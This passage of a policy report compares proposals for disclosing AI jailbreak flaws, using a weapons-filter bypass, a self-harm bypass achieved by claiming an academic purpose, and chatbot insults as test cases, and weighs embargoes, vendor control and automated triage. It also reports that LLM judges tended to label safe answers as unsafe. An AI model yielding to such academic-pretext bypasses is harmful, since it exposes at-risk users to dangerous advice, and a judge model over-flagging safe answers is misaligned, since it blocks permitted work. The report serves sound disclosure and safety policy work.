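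| Barton-Cooper and Gleave: clearinghouse | Accepted if the grading scale covers self-harm | Simultaneous notice to vendors and governments, an embargo, then credit and a bounty | A very low grade and probably no bounty |
| MLCommons: benchmark | Contributes to a published average for self-harm; prompts stay secret | Contributes only to an average across all models; prompts stay secret | Not measured, unless the insults amount to hate speech |
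| Transluce: two categories of flaw | Judged individually, probably with early publication | Advance notice, publication usually within 60 days, dangerous details withheld | Judged individually, with no strong reason to wait |

The proposals are most alike on the weapons bypass. Those that deal with timing call for telling vendors before the public, and several also call for warning every affected vendor. They differ on whether governments should be told at the same time as vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would include governments automatically, which could bring in useful expertise but could also make some finders nervous after the shutdown of Claude Fable 5.

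Other people may find such a simple bypass during the embargo. That is a reason to act quickly, but not to publish the wording, since even a few more people misusing it could do enormous harm. A sensible plan would be to notify all the developers on the same day and give them a few weeks to update their filters. The finder could then publish which developers had fixed the problem, without explaining how the bypass worked. A developer that needed longer would have to show what it was doing.

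The proposals differ much more on the self-harm bypass. Under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the finder and vendor might first spend weeks arguing over whether the model card covers it. If CERT/CC took the case, its normal timetable would delay publication by 45 days. Transluce's questions point towards telling the public sooner, because a precise fix is difficult when some students really do have such projects, and secrecy does little good when the user is the person most at risk.

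A distressed teenager could copy the wording, which is still a reason to leave it out. The finder can tell the vendor and the public on the same day that claiming an academic purpose sometimes gets past the chatbot's refusal, and send the exact conversation only to the vendor. If the vendor says it can install a fix within a week, waiting that long would be reasonable.

FLARE-AI's opening questions fit this case poorly. One is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. Most finders would answer no, and the form would then skip its questions about malicious use. That answer is technically correct, but a recipient that mainly looks for attacks might give the report low priority. If the advice has already hurt somebody, the finder can report an incident, which should get more attention.

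The insults don't need an embargo, so the proposals differ mainly on whether anyone should spend time on them. Cattell and colleagues note that people expect AI models to make occasional mistakes, and that some mistakes become reportable only when they happen often, while others are unacceptable even once. An insult from a general chatbot is the first kind, but one from a reading tutor for six-year-olds may be the second. The insults are the one case where the model card is clearly the best guide.

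### Would the rules work in practice?

All the proposals to make reporting easier would increase the number of reports, and the people who read them are already struggling. In July 2026, participants in an online forum run by the CVE Program (2026) said that AI had increased the volume of software reports and the work of checking, fixing and cataloguing them. They stressed that more reported flaws don't necessarily mean more risk, so it's important to decide what to handle first. The problem could be worse for simple bypasses, because a language model can reword one trick thousands of times. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute also warned of significant overheads, and Rowe notes that vendors without mature processes might mishandle the reports.

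Vendors can test jailbreak reports automatically, which is an advantage over software reports. Cattell and colleagues want the reporting system to rerun each submitted prompt and check the result. A program could also group reports that use the same trick and send one example to a person. But the program shouldn't make the final decision. MLCommons found that language models acting as judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe, so a fully automatic system would produce many false alarms.

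Another worry is that vendors would control the rules. They write the model cards under Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, and they would help design and pay for the clearinghouse. People from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA helped write the MLCommons benchmark. Vendors have to be involved to some extent, since only they can fix hosted models and explain what information they need. Outsiders are also unlikely to fund a bounty large enough to compete with a black market.

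Independent appeals would help, as would published figures on how often vendors overrule them. A publication date that the vendor can't veto would probably help more, because nobody would have to win an argument about severity. Transluce sets such a date for security vulnerabilities, with a 60-day limit that applies unless it agrees to an extension or has signed a confidentiality agreement. The clearinghouse proposal includes a limited embargo but doesn't specify the number of days, which its founders would need to choose before taking money from vendors.

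The new rules could be harder for individuals and small research groups to follow than for large organisations. The repeated attempts needed to measure a success rate cost money and may get the researcher banned. The clearinghouse would check everyone's identity, although some finders want to stay anonymous because they fear the vendor's reaction. Only three of the 12 reporting systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey allow anonymous reports. Small vendors may also lack the staff to connect their systems to a tool like FLARE-AI.

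FLARE-AI makes reporting easier for finders by requiring only six fields. Longpre and colleagues also had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had found, and then removed obstacles such as the lack of an "unknown" option. A clearinghouse could similarly accept a single conversation from an anonymous user and leave the vendor to measure the success rate. It would need to check identities only when it paid someone or gave them access to other people's jailbreaks.

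Most people who find simple bypasses will never read any of these rules, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Longpre and colleagues found that even many researchers who study AI flaws didn't know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic. A casual user who gets a surprising answer is more likely to post a screenshot than to contact CERT/CC.

Rules can still influence the people who deal with that screenshot. A journalist can leave out the wording, and a professional tester can check other vendors' models and warn those vendors. Vendors can put a proper reporting form next to the answer, so that users can find it without knowing that any policy exists. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they urgently need to know whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to. Of the 12 existing systems, only CERT/CC's and Google's include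 this question. For simple bypasses, asking whether the finder came across the bypass by accident would be just as useful, since many accidental discoveries would mean that an embargo was achieving very little.
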